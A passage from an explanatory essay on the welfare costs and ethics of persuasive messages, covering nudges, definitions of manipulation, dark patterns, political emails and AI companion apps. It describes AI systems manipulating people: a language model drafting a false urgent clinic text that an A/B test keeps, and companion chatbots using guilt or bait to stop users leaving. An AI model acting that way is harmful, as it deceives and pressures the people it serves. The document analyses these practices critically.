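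The average household would pay about $2.80 for another winter of reports, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary of the final results. One in five would pay at least $9. But 34% didn't want the reports even for free, and some would have paid to stop them.

Only 16 of the nearly 10,000 households had opted out. Far more households disliked the reports than contacted the utility to stop them, even if people who disliked them were more likely to answer the survey. Using an unsubscribe link takes less effort than making a phone call, but it still takes some. If annoyed donors in Denmark stayed on the list because they never got round to unsubscribing, the true annoyance cost there was higher than the model's estimate.

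Part of the burden on recipients was psychological. People valued the reports at $0.69 less when the survey reminded them that the reports compared them with their neighbours. People who used more energy were more likely to say the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

Allcott and Kessler compare this kind of guilt to a tax that raises no revenue. Suppose a household feels one cent of guilt for each unit of gas it uses, and so cuts its use from 100 units to 98. It still feels 98 cents of guilt about the gas it uses. A tax of one cent per unit could cut its use just as much, but the government could then spend the 98 cents or give it back. By contrast, a message that makes people proud of saving gas can benefit them beyond lowering their bill.

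The reports produced a net gain of $0.77 per household. But to save energy, each household bore about $2.10 in other costs, including money, time, discomfort and guilt. Leaving these out would have made the gain look almost four times as large. In the 2016 version of the study, the gain was $0.49 and the overstatement was sixfold, so the exact figures depend on the method.

Allcott and Kessler also trained an algorithm to choose which households should get the reports, based on the predicted gain in welfare. They estimate that this targeting would double the total gain. An optimiser can therefore benefit recipients if its target is a measure of what the messages are worth to them.

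### Who changes their behaviour

The average effect of a message can hide large differences between recipients. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people received public recognition for exercise or charitable behaviour. Recognition led people to do more in every experiment. The highest performers gained a lot from the attention, while the lowest performers suffered significant losses. A gym that emailed all its members a ranking by attendance could increase visits while making the members at the bottom dread its emails.

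Even a message that doesn't shame people can move average behavior in the right direction and still do harm. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), labels reduced demand for inefficient cars and sugary drinks but may have left people worse off overall, because the labels made people's mistakes more unequal.

In their working paper, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022) give the example of two soda drinkers. One pays no attention to health and drinks too much, while the other already thinks hard about health and drinks the right amount. The first may ignore a warning label, but the label may frighten the second into giving up a drink that was worth having.

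In simple economic models, the harm from a mistake grows with its square, so one error of $2 does as much damage as four errors of $1. Let the error be the amount by which a person overvalues the drink. In this invented example, the two labels have the same average effect:

| | Inattentive person's error | Careful person's error | Average error | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | $2 | $0 | $1.00 | 4 |
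| Label that moves the inattentive person | $1 | $0 | $0.50 | 1 |
| Label that moves the careful person | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 | 5 |

Both labels halve the average error, but one cuts the harm by three-quarters and the other increases it.

Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to see which case was closer to reality. They measured how far each person's choices were from that person's best option, then recorded what the person would pay before and after seeing a label. People in the car experiment chose between hypothetical leases, while about a fifth of participants in the drinks experiment received a drink they had chosen. The car labels' effects had no clear relation to people's mistakes, but the drink labels most affected people who were making smaller mistakes.

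Without a tax on these products, the estimates suggest the drink labels did slightly more good than harm and the car labels slightly more harm than good. With a tax that already corrects the average mistake, both kinds of label did harm. Graphic health warnings reduced demand for sugary drinks more than an enlarged nutrition label, but did less for welfare, and people found them very unpleasant. The numbers may not carry over to real shops, since the experiments were artificial, but the logic applies wherever some people give a warning more attention than others do.

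A message can probably raise response rates even when most of the people who respond would be better off ignoring it. A bank's alert that "your savings are falling behind" may have the most effect on anxious customers who already save enough, while those who save too little delete it unread. The bank's response rate would still rise. In the formula, b is the average gain among the people who change their behaviour. If most of them are making a mistake by responding, b is negative, and the message harms recipients even if it takes none of their attention.

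### Nudges compared with prices

None of this shows that nudges are generally harmful. In *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, a Chicago working paper, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026) collected 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes for cigarettes, alcohol, flu vaccines, electricity and water, and estimated what price change would have the same effect as the average nudge. The average nudge cuts electricity use by 4.75%, and a 1% price rise cuts it by 0.45%, so the nudge has the same effect as a tax of about 11%. For flu vaccines, the average nudge has the same effect as a subsidy covering the full price.

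The vaccine figure is probably too high for a typical text. It is based on an average increase of 35% in vaccinations, while the Walmart texts raised them by about 7%, which would equal the effect of a subsidy of roughly 20%. List and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the vaccine studies, though they report that their main conclusions hold after correcting for it.

Each public dollar spent on a nudge produces an estimated $2 of benefits for electricity and $62 for flu vaccines, counting benefits to other people. Nudges changed more behaviour per dollar than taxes or subsidies in all five markets studied, but the cheapest way to change behaviour often didn't do the most good in total. For energy, the best tax would produce about seven times the total benefit of the best nudge.

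The main estimates assume that nudges fully correct people's mistakes and have no psychological cost. List and colleagues also tried less favourable assumptions, including estimates from the label experiments, and could change the ranking of policies in only one of the five markets. But in their model the psychological cost rises with how much of the product a person consumes. That suits a picture on a cigarette packet, which heavy smokers see more often, but not a vaccination text, which also interrupts everyone who never gets the shot. The $62 therefore leaves out most of the annoyance, so it doesn't justify texting people without limit.

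### When other people benefit

Some messages are worth sending even if the recipient loses a little. A flu shot also protects the people nearby, lower energy use means less pollution, and a gift to DanChurchAid can help a hungry child. If e is the benefit to others from each person who acts, the message does good overall when

p × (b + e) > c,

leaving aside the cost of sending it.

Even on the pessimistic Danish estimate, the email can pass this test. The average donor lost 1.69 kroner and the charity gained one, so the email did good overall if a krone did at least 1.7 times as much good with the charity as with the donor. That is plausible for a charity that helps very poor people and spends its money well. It is less certain if people who give to DanChurchAid then give less to other charities, which the estimate leaves out.

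This argument justifies the email as a way to help children, and the charity should defend it that way instead of calling it a service to donors. It gives commercial senders little support. A shop's extra profit also benefits someone other than the recipient, but counting it would excuse almost any message that sells. A fairer test for the shop is whether customers gain enough from their purchases to make up for the annoyance.

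### Whether people know what a message is worth to them

Willingness to pay reflects a message's value only as well as recipients can judge it. People who underestimate how much they forget, for example, will undervalue reminders. *When Do Reminders Work?* reports a field experiment on medical adherence with over 4,000 pregnant women in South Africa. Their demand for reminders was extremely strong from the start and grew once they had received some, which suggests that people learn how useful reminders are by getting them. Partly for this reason, Allcott and Kessler asked households to value the energy reports only after a winter of receiving them.

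The South African results also suggest that reminders are not always a burden. Many of the women wanted them. Plain reminders and those with a moral appeal both raised the share who said they followed their treatment, but reminders with added health information lowered it. The researchers could explain this pattern only by assuming that some people find reminders much more burdensome than others do.

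People can also undervalue a message because they dislike its content. A defendant may hate being told that missing court could lead to arrest, and might pay a dollar not to hear it, but the text may still keep him out of jail. For such messages, records of what happened to recipients are better evidence of value than what they would pay.

The opposite error is harder to catch. A patient who believes the clinic's false "last chance" text may be grateful for it and willing to pay for more such warnings. She would report being satisfied in a survey, but the amount she would pay depends on her believing the text.

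## What makes an influence manipulative

Whether the clinic treats a patient fairly by sending its "last chance" text depends on how the text influences her, even if she is grateful for it. Philosophers generally place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative. But many innocent influences, such as charm or a clean shirt at a job interview, also fall between the two, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes manipulation from these.

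The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" would answer both, but wouldn't help a clinic decide whether its text message is wrongful. Most definitions therefore identify manipulation by some other feature, which may help explain why manipulation is wrong when it is.

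### Five definitions

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. On a strict reading, an influence is manipulative if it produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message, which probably doesn't work as people imagine. Nagging and guilt trips don't meet this condition, because their targets still think about what to do. A looser reading counts every non-rational influence, which is too broad because it includes wearing a clean shirt to make a good impression and showing people frightening pictures of the dangers of smoking.

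Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, drops the idea of bypassing and holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons by exploiting people's ability to deliberate. This fits the "last chance" text well, because the patient reasons sensibly from a false premise. Renzo still has to settle whether the reasons that count are the ones she really has or the ones she would recognise.

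Noggle's own definition, from 1996, is that manipulation is *trickery*, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The manipulator's own ideals are the standard, so a person who passes on a false rumour in good faith is mistaken but not manipulative.

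Pressure is the hardest case for this definition. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch. She may believe nothing false, and her alarm is appropriate. In 2025 Noggle widened the definition to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. Giving in to pressure is a mistake if people act against their own better judgement, like a dieter who takes a third helping to stop the host from nagging. The wider definition may still not cover the wife, because she may be right to eat the lunch.

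Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as *hidden influence*. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences a person's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how they decide. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulation by chatbots, similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. Read literally, this second definition would exclude most marketing messages, because everyone knows that a shop wants to sell things. But recipients rarely know why they were sent one wording rather than another.

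Some manipulation is open. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses Anne Barnhill's example of a father who keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know what he is doing, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at covert ones, and they point out that people who notice an influence can take it into account when they decide. But the father may not be trying to hide anything, and his daughter can notice the pressure and still give in.

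Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, an influence no longer counts as manipulation when the target sees through it by luck, and staying alert can seem like the victim's duty. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by allowing that someone can try to manipulate and fail, as when a car dealer's flattery fools nobody.

Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does too little to engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. How much engagement is enough depends on the choice. Reminding someone that a bill is due is not manipulation, and neither is warning a driver about an imminent crash, even though the driver has no time to reflect. Barnhill (2016) questioned this definition because some responses, such as liking a certain food, are properly automatic, and a friend who changes one with a vivid picture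 may be manipulating even though nobody needed to reflect. Sunstein had already conceded in a footnote that such cases may fall outside his definition.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein's newer wording is influence that doesn't *respect* a person's capacity for reflection. This wording handles lies better than his earlier one. The "last chance" text may get a patient to think hard about rearranging her work shift, so it engages her capacity for reflection, but lying to her doesn't respect that capacity. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Sunstein gives two quite different accounts and doubts that any single one will cover everything.

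Klenk's definition turns on what manipulators neglect. Someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons there are for it.

Such a manipulator uses whatever works best, whether that is a good argument or a lie. Klenk at first called this influence careless, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) prefers *indifferent*, because manipulators often plan with great care.

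This account covers the husband, the father and the liar without a separate clause for each, but it also covers people who seem to do nothing wrong. A parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making a game of it doesn't care whether the game shows why coats are useful. Klenk accepts that result because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and thinks parents often manipulate small children. His verdict on a politician who cares nothing for the environment but wins an election with good arguments for protecting it is harder to accept. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she chose the arguments for their effect, but the voters got good reasons and responded to them, so it seems at least as natural to call her insincere as manipulative.

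### The clinic's messages under each definition

Suppose for now that someone on the clinic's staff wrote each of the five texts by hand, knew the facts and wanted more confirmations. The table adds the "reserved for you" wording from the vaccination studies, assuming nobody had set a dose aside.

| Message | Bypasses reason (strict) | Trickery | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Indifference |
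|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | No | No | No | No | No, if the writer chose it to inform |
| Planning reminder | No | No | No | No | No, if the writer chose it to help patients plan |
| Guilt appeal | No | Only if the writer thinks the guilt undeserved | No, the appeal is open | Borderline | Only if the writer didn't care whether it gave a good reason |
| Hidden-cancel reminder | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
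| False "last chance" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Reserved for you" | No | Yes, if the writer wanted people to believe in a personal dose | Probably | Borderline | Yes, if the writer chose it only because it worked |

The five definitions agree more than the dispute over them suggests. The plain and planning reminders are not manipulative under any of them, and the false "last chance" text is manipulative under all except strict bypassing. Strict bypassing can be set aside, because a definition of manipulation that excludes an outright lie about the clinic's free slots is not much use for judging messages.

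The hidden-cancel reminder contains no false sentence. It draws attention to the large "confirm" button and away from the option to cancel. Under Noggle's definition, this is a fault in attention, which doesn't require a false belief. Some patients may tap the button without thinking at all, which is why the entry in the bypassing column is "partly."

Of the rows in the table, "Reserved for you" depends most on the facts. A pharmacy that sets a dose aside is giving useful information, and a patient who takes the phrase to mean "in stock" is hardly misled. If the phrase works by making people feel that the dose already belongs to them, few would notice the effect, so it comes close to hidden influence. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, argues that a nudge with a legitimate aim is harder to object to when it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. A health system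 could publish the wording and its reasons for using it, or make the text true by setting the doses aside.

### Where the definitions disagree

If the guilt appeal is true because the most popular doctors are full, even though others have free slots, then missing a visit deprives someone of care. That is a reason to attend, and some guilt about wasting a slot is fitting. On the trickery definition, whether the appeal is manipulative depends on how much guilt is fitting. A patient who has skipped three visits may deserve the guilt the text causes, but one who has never missed a visit does not, and the clinic sends both the same text.

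Under Noggle's 1996 definition, whether a guilt appeal is manipulative depends on whether the sender thinks the guilt is appropriate. The father in Barnhill's example sincerely thinks that his daughter ought to feel guilty, so he would not count as manipulating her, which is an odd result. Other philosophers ask instead whether the feeling really is inappropriate. That standard is better for organisations, because under Noggle's they could excuse any appeal by believing strongly enough in their own cause.

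True statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who mentions real, recent crashes to keep a person off a plane. The clinic could do the same with the story of a patient who died after missing a check-up. Every word might be accurate, but most readers would still badly misjudge their own risk.

Openly announced pressure divides the definitions differently. Suppose the clinic writes, "We will text you every day until you confirm." Nothing in this message is false or hidden, and the Michigan letter that promised to tell neighbours who had voted was just as open. Neither counts as hidden influence, or as trickery in Noggle's original sense.

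Many people would still call messages manipulative if they use pressure without trickery, and some philosophers treat pressure short of coercion as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describe a patient who takes a drug mainly to avoid upsetting the doctor. A definition can cover such cases by adding "or pressure" to "trickery", but that doesn't explain what the two have in common.

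Klenk's definition handles this case better. The daily texts give patients a reason to tap, which is to make the texts stop. But the clinic created that reason, and it has nothing to do with whether the patient should see a doctor. If the clinic would send the texts either way, it is indifferent in Klenk's sense. Consent changes the case because people can agree to be influenced, as Carroll and colleagues point out. A forgetful patient who asked for daily texts has no grounds to complain about getting them.

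The last disputed case is a misleading message that helps its recipient. Suppose a patient believes the "last chance" text and comes in, and the doctor finds a tumour early enough to treat it. On most definitions, the clinic still manipulated her. Barnhill's 2014 version of the trickery definition is an exception because it requires the influence to be typically or probably against the person's interest. On that version, a clinic that lied only to people who needed a check-up might not be manipulating them.

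Benefiting a patient doesn't seem to stop a clinic's influence from being manipulative. It is more natural to say that the clinic manipulated the patient and the result was good. Sunstein takes this view and accepts that a doctor may sometimes do good by manipulating a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Many philosophers add that manipulation still counts against an act even when the benefits outweigh it, so an honest way of getting the same benefit would be better.

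The clinic could get most of the benefit honestly, by sending the planning reminder. The lie got 80 more confirmations per 1,000 patients than the reminder did. Only those 80 can count in its favour, and to get them the clinic has to lie to all 1,000.

Disagreements like these have led some philosophers to give up on a single definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, with no sharp boundary and no set of features that every case must share. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it often matters more to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. This is good advice for senders, because a clinic that sees its text makes blameless patients feel guilty can decide whether to stop without first settling whether the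 text is manipulation.

### Manipulation, lying and harm

Sunstein uses the standard definition of a lie, which is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe but intends another person to believe. Deception is broader, because true statements can also deceive. An airline deceives customers if it advertises a ticket at "just $199" and leaves out fees that bring the total to $299. Susser and colleagues regard deception as one kind of manipulation. But manipulation, lying and harm can each occur without the other two.

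Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen involves no lie and may improve customers' health. Susser and colleagues still think it is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias in how they choose, though they add that it may be justified. A receptionist who tells a patient that her cancellation is "no trouble at all" when it causes a lot of trouble is lying, but the lie isn't meant to steer any decision and harms nobody. A plain, accurate reminder can do serious harm if it appears on a shared phone and reveals a visit that the patient was hiding from a violent partner.

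A message can be manipulative even if every sentence in it is true or its recipients benefit. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and autonomy and because it displaces their choices about their own lives. Displacing those choices tends to make people worse off, because they usually know their own interests best (Sunstein, 2015). This argument is weaker when the manipulator is well informed and caring, as a good doctor might be, but it applies fully to a sender that optimises for clicks.

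### When software chooses the message

Most of these definitions refer to what a person attempts, intends or aims at. In the invented clinic there may be no such person. A language model drafted five texts, an A/B test kept the one with the most taps, and perhaps nobody read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem with an algorithm that tests notifications and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. Such an algorithm could easily end up using influences that everyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

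If manipulation required an intention, senders could escape the charge by not looking at what they send, even though the patients would believe the same falsehood whether or not anyone intended it.

A better response is to look for the fault in the sender. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate people without intending to mislead them, if he aims to get them to do what he wants and is reckless about how. The clinic did this when it sought confirmations and let software pick the wording without checks. Baron's view also puts the responsibility on people who can change the system. Their excuse gets weaker with time, because the clinic can no longer plead ignorance once a manager has read the winning text and left it running.

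The difficult case is a sender that takes care and still gets it wrong. Staff might check every draft for false claims but miss a phrase that anxious patients misread as a hint about their test results. The misreading gets the phrase more taps, so the software keeps sending it. Nobody was reckless, and it would be unfair to accuse the staff of manipulation. Yet it is no accident that the system keeps exploiting a weakness in how some patients decide.

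Carroll and colleagues wrote about exactly this kind of case, in which an AI system manipulates people though its designers never meant it to. They describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ:

- *Incentive*: changing people in a certain way would raise the system's reward in training. Having an incentive doesn't guarantee that the system acts on it.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this.
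- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a useful sign that sometimes misleads. Measuring it is awkward, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.
- *Harm*: on one definition, the person would have been better off without the system's action. Someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and what counts as better.

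To find an incentive, one can draw the chain of causes that leads from the system's choice to its score. If the chain runs through something about the person, the system has an incentive to change it. One chain at the clinic looks like this:

"last chance" text → patient believes there will be no other opening → tap → higher score.

The plain reminder also raises the score, by helping the patient remember her appointment. So the clinic's objective creates an incentive to mislead patients as well as a good incentive to remind them, although nobody intended the incentive to mislead.

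Intent is harder to establish. One approach that Carroll and colleagues discuss is to ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A bandit algorithm would, since it would soon send fewer falsely urgent messages if patients stopped tapping on them. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) draw a similar line between language models that produce falsehoods at random and those that deceive strategically, depending on rewards or instructions. At the clinic, the language model may have drafted the false text at random, but the A/B test kept it because patients tapped on it.

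This is still a limited kind of intent. The bandit keeps no record of what patients believe, so it can aim to get taps but not to create false beliefs. A language model that plans before it writes might aim to create a false belief in a fuller sense, but Jones and Bergen report that researchers disagree about whether such models have beliefs or intentions. The table shows how much else can vary when a message's wording stays the same.

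| How the false "last chance" text reached a patient | Incentive | Intent | Covertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model drafted it at random, and the clinic sent it without counting taps | None | None | High |
| A bandit was still trying it out | Present | None yet | High |
| A bandit kept sending it because it got more taps | Present | To get taps, in a thin sense | High |
| A staff member wrote it, knowing it was false | Depends on what the staff member gains | To mislead | High |

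The table has no column for harm because harm depends on the patient, not on where the text came from. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would be too broad, since it would count covert and harmful behaviour that a system was only trying out. That is reasonable if the aim is to find systems that need fixing. But a patient who got the text during the trial phase rearranged her shift for the same false reason as those who got it afterwards. Intent helps to show whether a system will keep misleading people, but is much less useful for showing whether it has wronged a particular person.

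Klenk adapts his definition to software with one small change, replacing the manipulator's aim with the system's *function*, meaning the effect on people that explains why the system works as it does. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, even if no single designer wanted that. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and whether the viewer has a reason to watch a video doesn't affect which one it chooses.

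On this view, a system that selects messages only for responses is one of the clearest possible cases of manipulation. Its score doesn't measure whether a text shows the patient a reason to come. The system is manipulative even if its scoring gives lies no advantage, because it judges lies and good reasons alike by the responses they get. Of all the definitions, this one describes the clinic's optimiser most accurately.

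It also has the strange consequence that, if the clinic's software chooses texts by taps alone, the last column in the table of messages changes to "yes" in every row, including the one for the plain reminder. Two patients could get the same reminder, one from a receptionist who wanted to inform her and the other from software that chose it because it won an A/B test, and only the second would count as a target of manipulation. Klenk admits that avoiding too broad a definition is a key challenge. He can also repeat that manipulation is not always wrong, but most readers take the word as an accusation, which seems misplaced for "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 10:00."

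The strangeness mostly goes away if we use indifference to judge the procedure that chooses messages, and trickery to judge the messages themselves. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees is faulty even when the patient's temperature happens to be 37. Likewise, a procedure that selects for taps alone is faulty even in a week when the plain reminder wins, because nothing in it would stop the lie from winning the week after. If the clinic removed misleading drafts before testing the rest, honesty would partly explain whichever message it sent, and the charge of indifference would be much weaker. Without that step, a patient who gets the plain reminder has no complaint about its wording, but she could still object that the clinic would have lied to her if the lie had scored higher.

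## Sludge and dark patterns in messages

The clinic's hidden-cancel reminder uses the same words as the plain one but gets more confirmations, because its cancellation link is in pale grey type two pages further on. *Sludge* is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want, such as those two extra pages. A *dark pattern* is a design that tricks or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as pale grey type that leaves patients thinking they can only confirm.

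### Obstructing people and tricking them

Thaler popularised the word sludge as a name for the misuse of his ideas. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), he calls it "nudging for evil". In a passage that The Decision Lab quotes, he writes that sludge can discourage people from doing something in their interest, such as claiming a rebate, or encourage something self-defeating, such as investing in a deal that is too good to be true. He also told a reporter that its two defining characteristics are "friction and bad intentions" (Quartz, *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*).

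Neither characteristic fits every case. The person who falls for the investment faces no obstruction, and a lot of friction is created without bad intent. For example, a university that requires students to get a doctor's referral before they can see a counsellor may only be following its procedures, but some students will still give up.

Other researchers define sludge without reference to intentions. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* cites Sunstein among those who use the word for situations that impede behaviour by creating friction, and applies it to any intervention that deters an action through friction. This definition is too broad for judging messages, because it would include a bank's "Are you sure?" before a large transfer. Friction matters to the recipient when it exceeds what the task needs and blocks something she wants to do.

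The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010. He now prefers "deceptive pattern", and his book and website are both called Deceptive Patterns. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into acting.

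The middle part of that definition overlaps with sludge, and many lists of dark patterns include obstruction. The distinction still matters because the two need different remedies. Telling people about a trick can defeat it, since a countdown won't hurry anyone who knows it restarts every night. Disclosure helps much less with friction, because a customer who knows exactly how to cancel by phone still has to make the call. Its effect on pressure is somewhere in between, since an obvious guilt trip can still work.

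Most catalogues of dark patterns come from websites. According to *Dark patterns in online shopping*, a 2019 study by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used a crawler to search more than 11,000 shopping sites and found almost 2,000 examples. But a sender can also design parts of a message, such as the sender's name, the subject line, the buttons and what happens after a tap. The table gives an invented example of each of five common tactics. The first four are dark patterns and the last is sludge.

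| Tactic | Example in a message | If the recipient knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency | A charity's text says a donor will triple all gifts "until midnight", and the same text goes out again the next day | She can ignore the deadline |
| Fake personal reply | A campaign's first email to her has the subject line "Re: your question" | She can delete it, but she may have opened it already |
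| Shaming opt-out | A shop's email has two buttons, "Send my discount" and "No thanks, I'd rather waste money" | The wording can still embarrass her |
| Concealed advertising | "A note from your care team" links to vitamins, and the vitamin maker paid for the text | She can treat it as an advert |
| Hard unsubscribing | The unsubscribe link leads to a login page, a survey and a second email to confirm | She still has to go through every step |

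### How many more people say yes

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how much such designs change people's choices. They gave a sample of Americans a survey about privacy whose main questions were decoys. Near the end, the survey offered each participant a data protection and identity theft plan. Participants believed they would have to pay for it, though the researchers took no money and explained the deception afterwards.

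The control group could accept or decline. The mild design recommended accepting, moved the option to refuse to a further screen, and worded it as not wanting to protect one's data. The aggressive design also made people who kept refusing go through several screens about identity theft. In slides for California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz (2022) gives acceptance rates of 11% for the control group, 26% for the mild design and 42% for the aggressive one. The aggressive design's rate is 3.8 times the control group's, slightly below the "more than four times" in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

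If the designs didn't put off anyone who would have accepted the plain offer, then 15 of every 26 people who accepted under the mild design did so because of it, as did 31 of every 42 under the aggressive one. A company looking only at its sign-ups could not tell these people from the customers who wanted the plan.

Some participants quit the survey partway through. Counting them as refusals lowers the mild design's rate to 25% and the aggressive one's from 42% to 37%, which implies that about one in eight people quit the aggressive version. A sender that calculates its response rate only among people who reach the last screen will miss these dropouts, and its design will appear to perform better as more people quit.

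The aggressive design also provoked a strong backlash, while the mild one did not. The mild design is therefore more attractive to a business, since it more than doubled acceptance and lost little goodwill. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were especially effective. Messages telling people to act now did not increase acceptance. Upworthy's "last chance" headline also did badly, so a sender that lies about deadlines may deceive people without getting more responses.

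People may not be able to protect themselves just by paying attention. Strahilevitz and three colleagues tested this with a realistic imitation of a video streaming site, according to the University of Chicago Law School. More than 1,700 people signed up and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private setting each time, and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some versions of the site made important information less visible, preselected the less private option, added clicks for people who wanted privacy, or kept asking them to reconsider.

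The designs led people to give up more privacy even when protecting it was their assigned goal. They affected people of all incomes, ages and education levels. This is consistent with the earlier result on education, since one group can be more vulnerable even when every group is affected. The participants with an assigned goal provide the clearest evidence of harm because the researchers knew what each of them was trying to do, which senders rarely know about their recipients.

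### Political emails

Few senders have a stronger motive than political campaigns to get their messages opened. About a fifth of political emails are opened, according to Deceptive Patterns. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines how campaigns try to raise that share, using some 300,000 emails collected from the 2020 US election cycle.

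GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*, a notice from a German social science institute, summarises an interim analysis of six tactics that senders use to get people to open an email. The analysis covered the first 100,000 emails, from over 2,800 campaigns and organisations. Most of these emails contained at least one of the tactics, and the median sender used them in 43% of its emails.

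The 43% figure covers very different tactics. Some emails use sensational subject lines, such as "Trump said WHAT?!", an example from MPR News' *Action required leadership chose you*. These exploit curiosity, but recipients can see what they are. Others use a sender name that makes a first email look like part of a conversation, which the interim summary on Deceptive Patterns calls "more devious". The Cyber Post describes names such as "John, me (2)", which imitate how an inbox shows a thread the recipient has already answered. In the full collection, outright deceptive tactics were much rarer than sensational ones. The claim that "manipulative tactics are the norm" is therefore true mainly of clickbait, and the 43% is not a rate of lying.

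A fake thread only has to fool the recipient until she opens the email. She then sees that she has never written to John and deletes it in annoyance, but the campaign's software has already recorded an open, and nothing she does afterwards removes that record.

Opening the email can also expose the recipient to a worse trick in the body, such as a misleading promise to match donations. A real donor backed the Danish charity's promise of extra money, but a campaign could send nearly the same sentence without one, and nobody could tell from the text. Mathur, Wang and colleagues think these tactics do the most harm to people with low digital literacy. They also found that senders refined the tactics with A/B tests, so at least some campaigns chose tricks by measured response.

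### Answering a goodbye

A message can also be one turn in a conversation. Companion apps offer an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so the company gains when people stay longer. Here the company is the sender, and it measures success by whether the user keeps chatting.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot records, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. In some of the sets, they did so in more than half of the longest conversations. The app can tell from a goodbye that the user is about to leave, and it can still reply before they do.

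The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, bait or some other emotional pressure to prolong the chat. The share ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

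De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". It is a share of replies to simulated users after a very short chat, so regular users may get a higher or lower share. None of the 200 replies from the sixth app, Flourish, was manipulative. Flourish is a wellness app that had no paid extras or advertising at the time. One app isn't enough to show that the business model explains the difference, but it does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

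To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, which was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

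| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100, separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Bait: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
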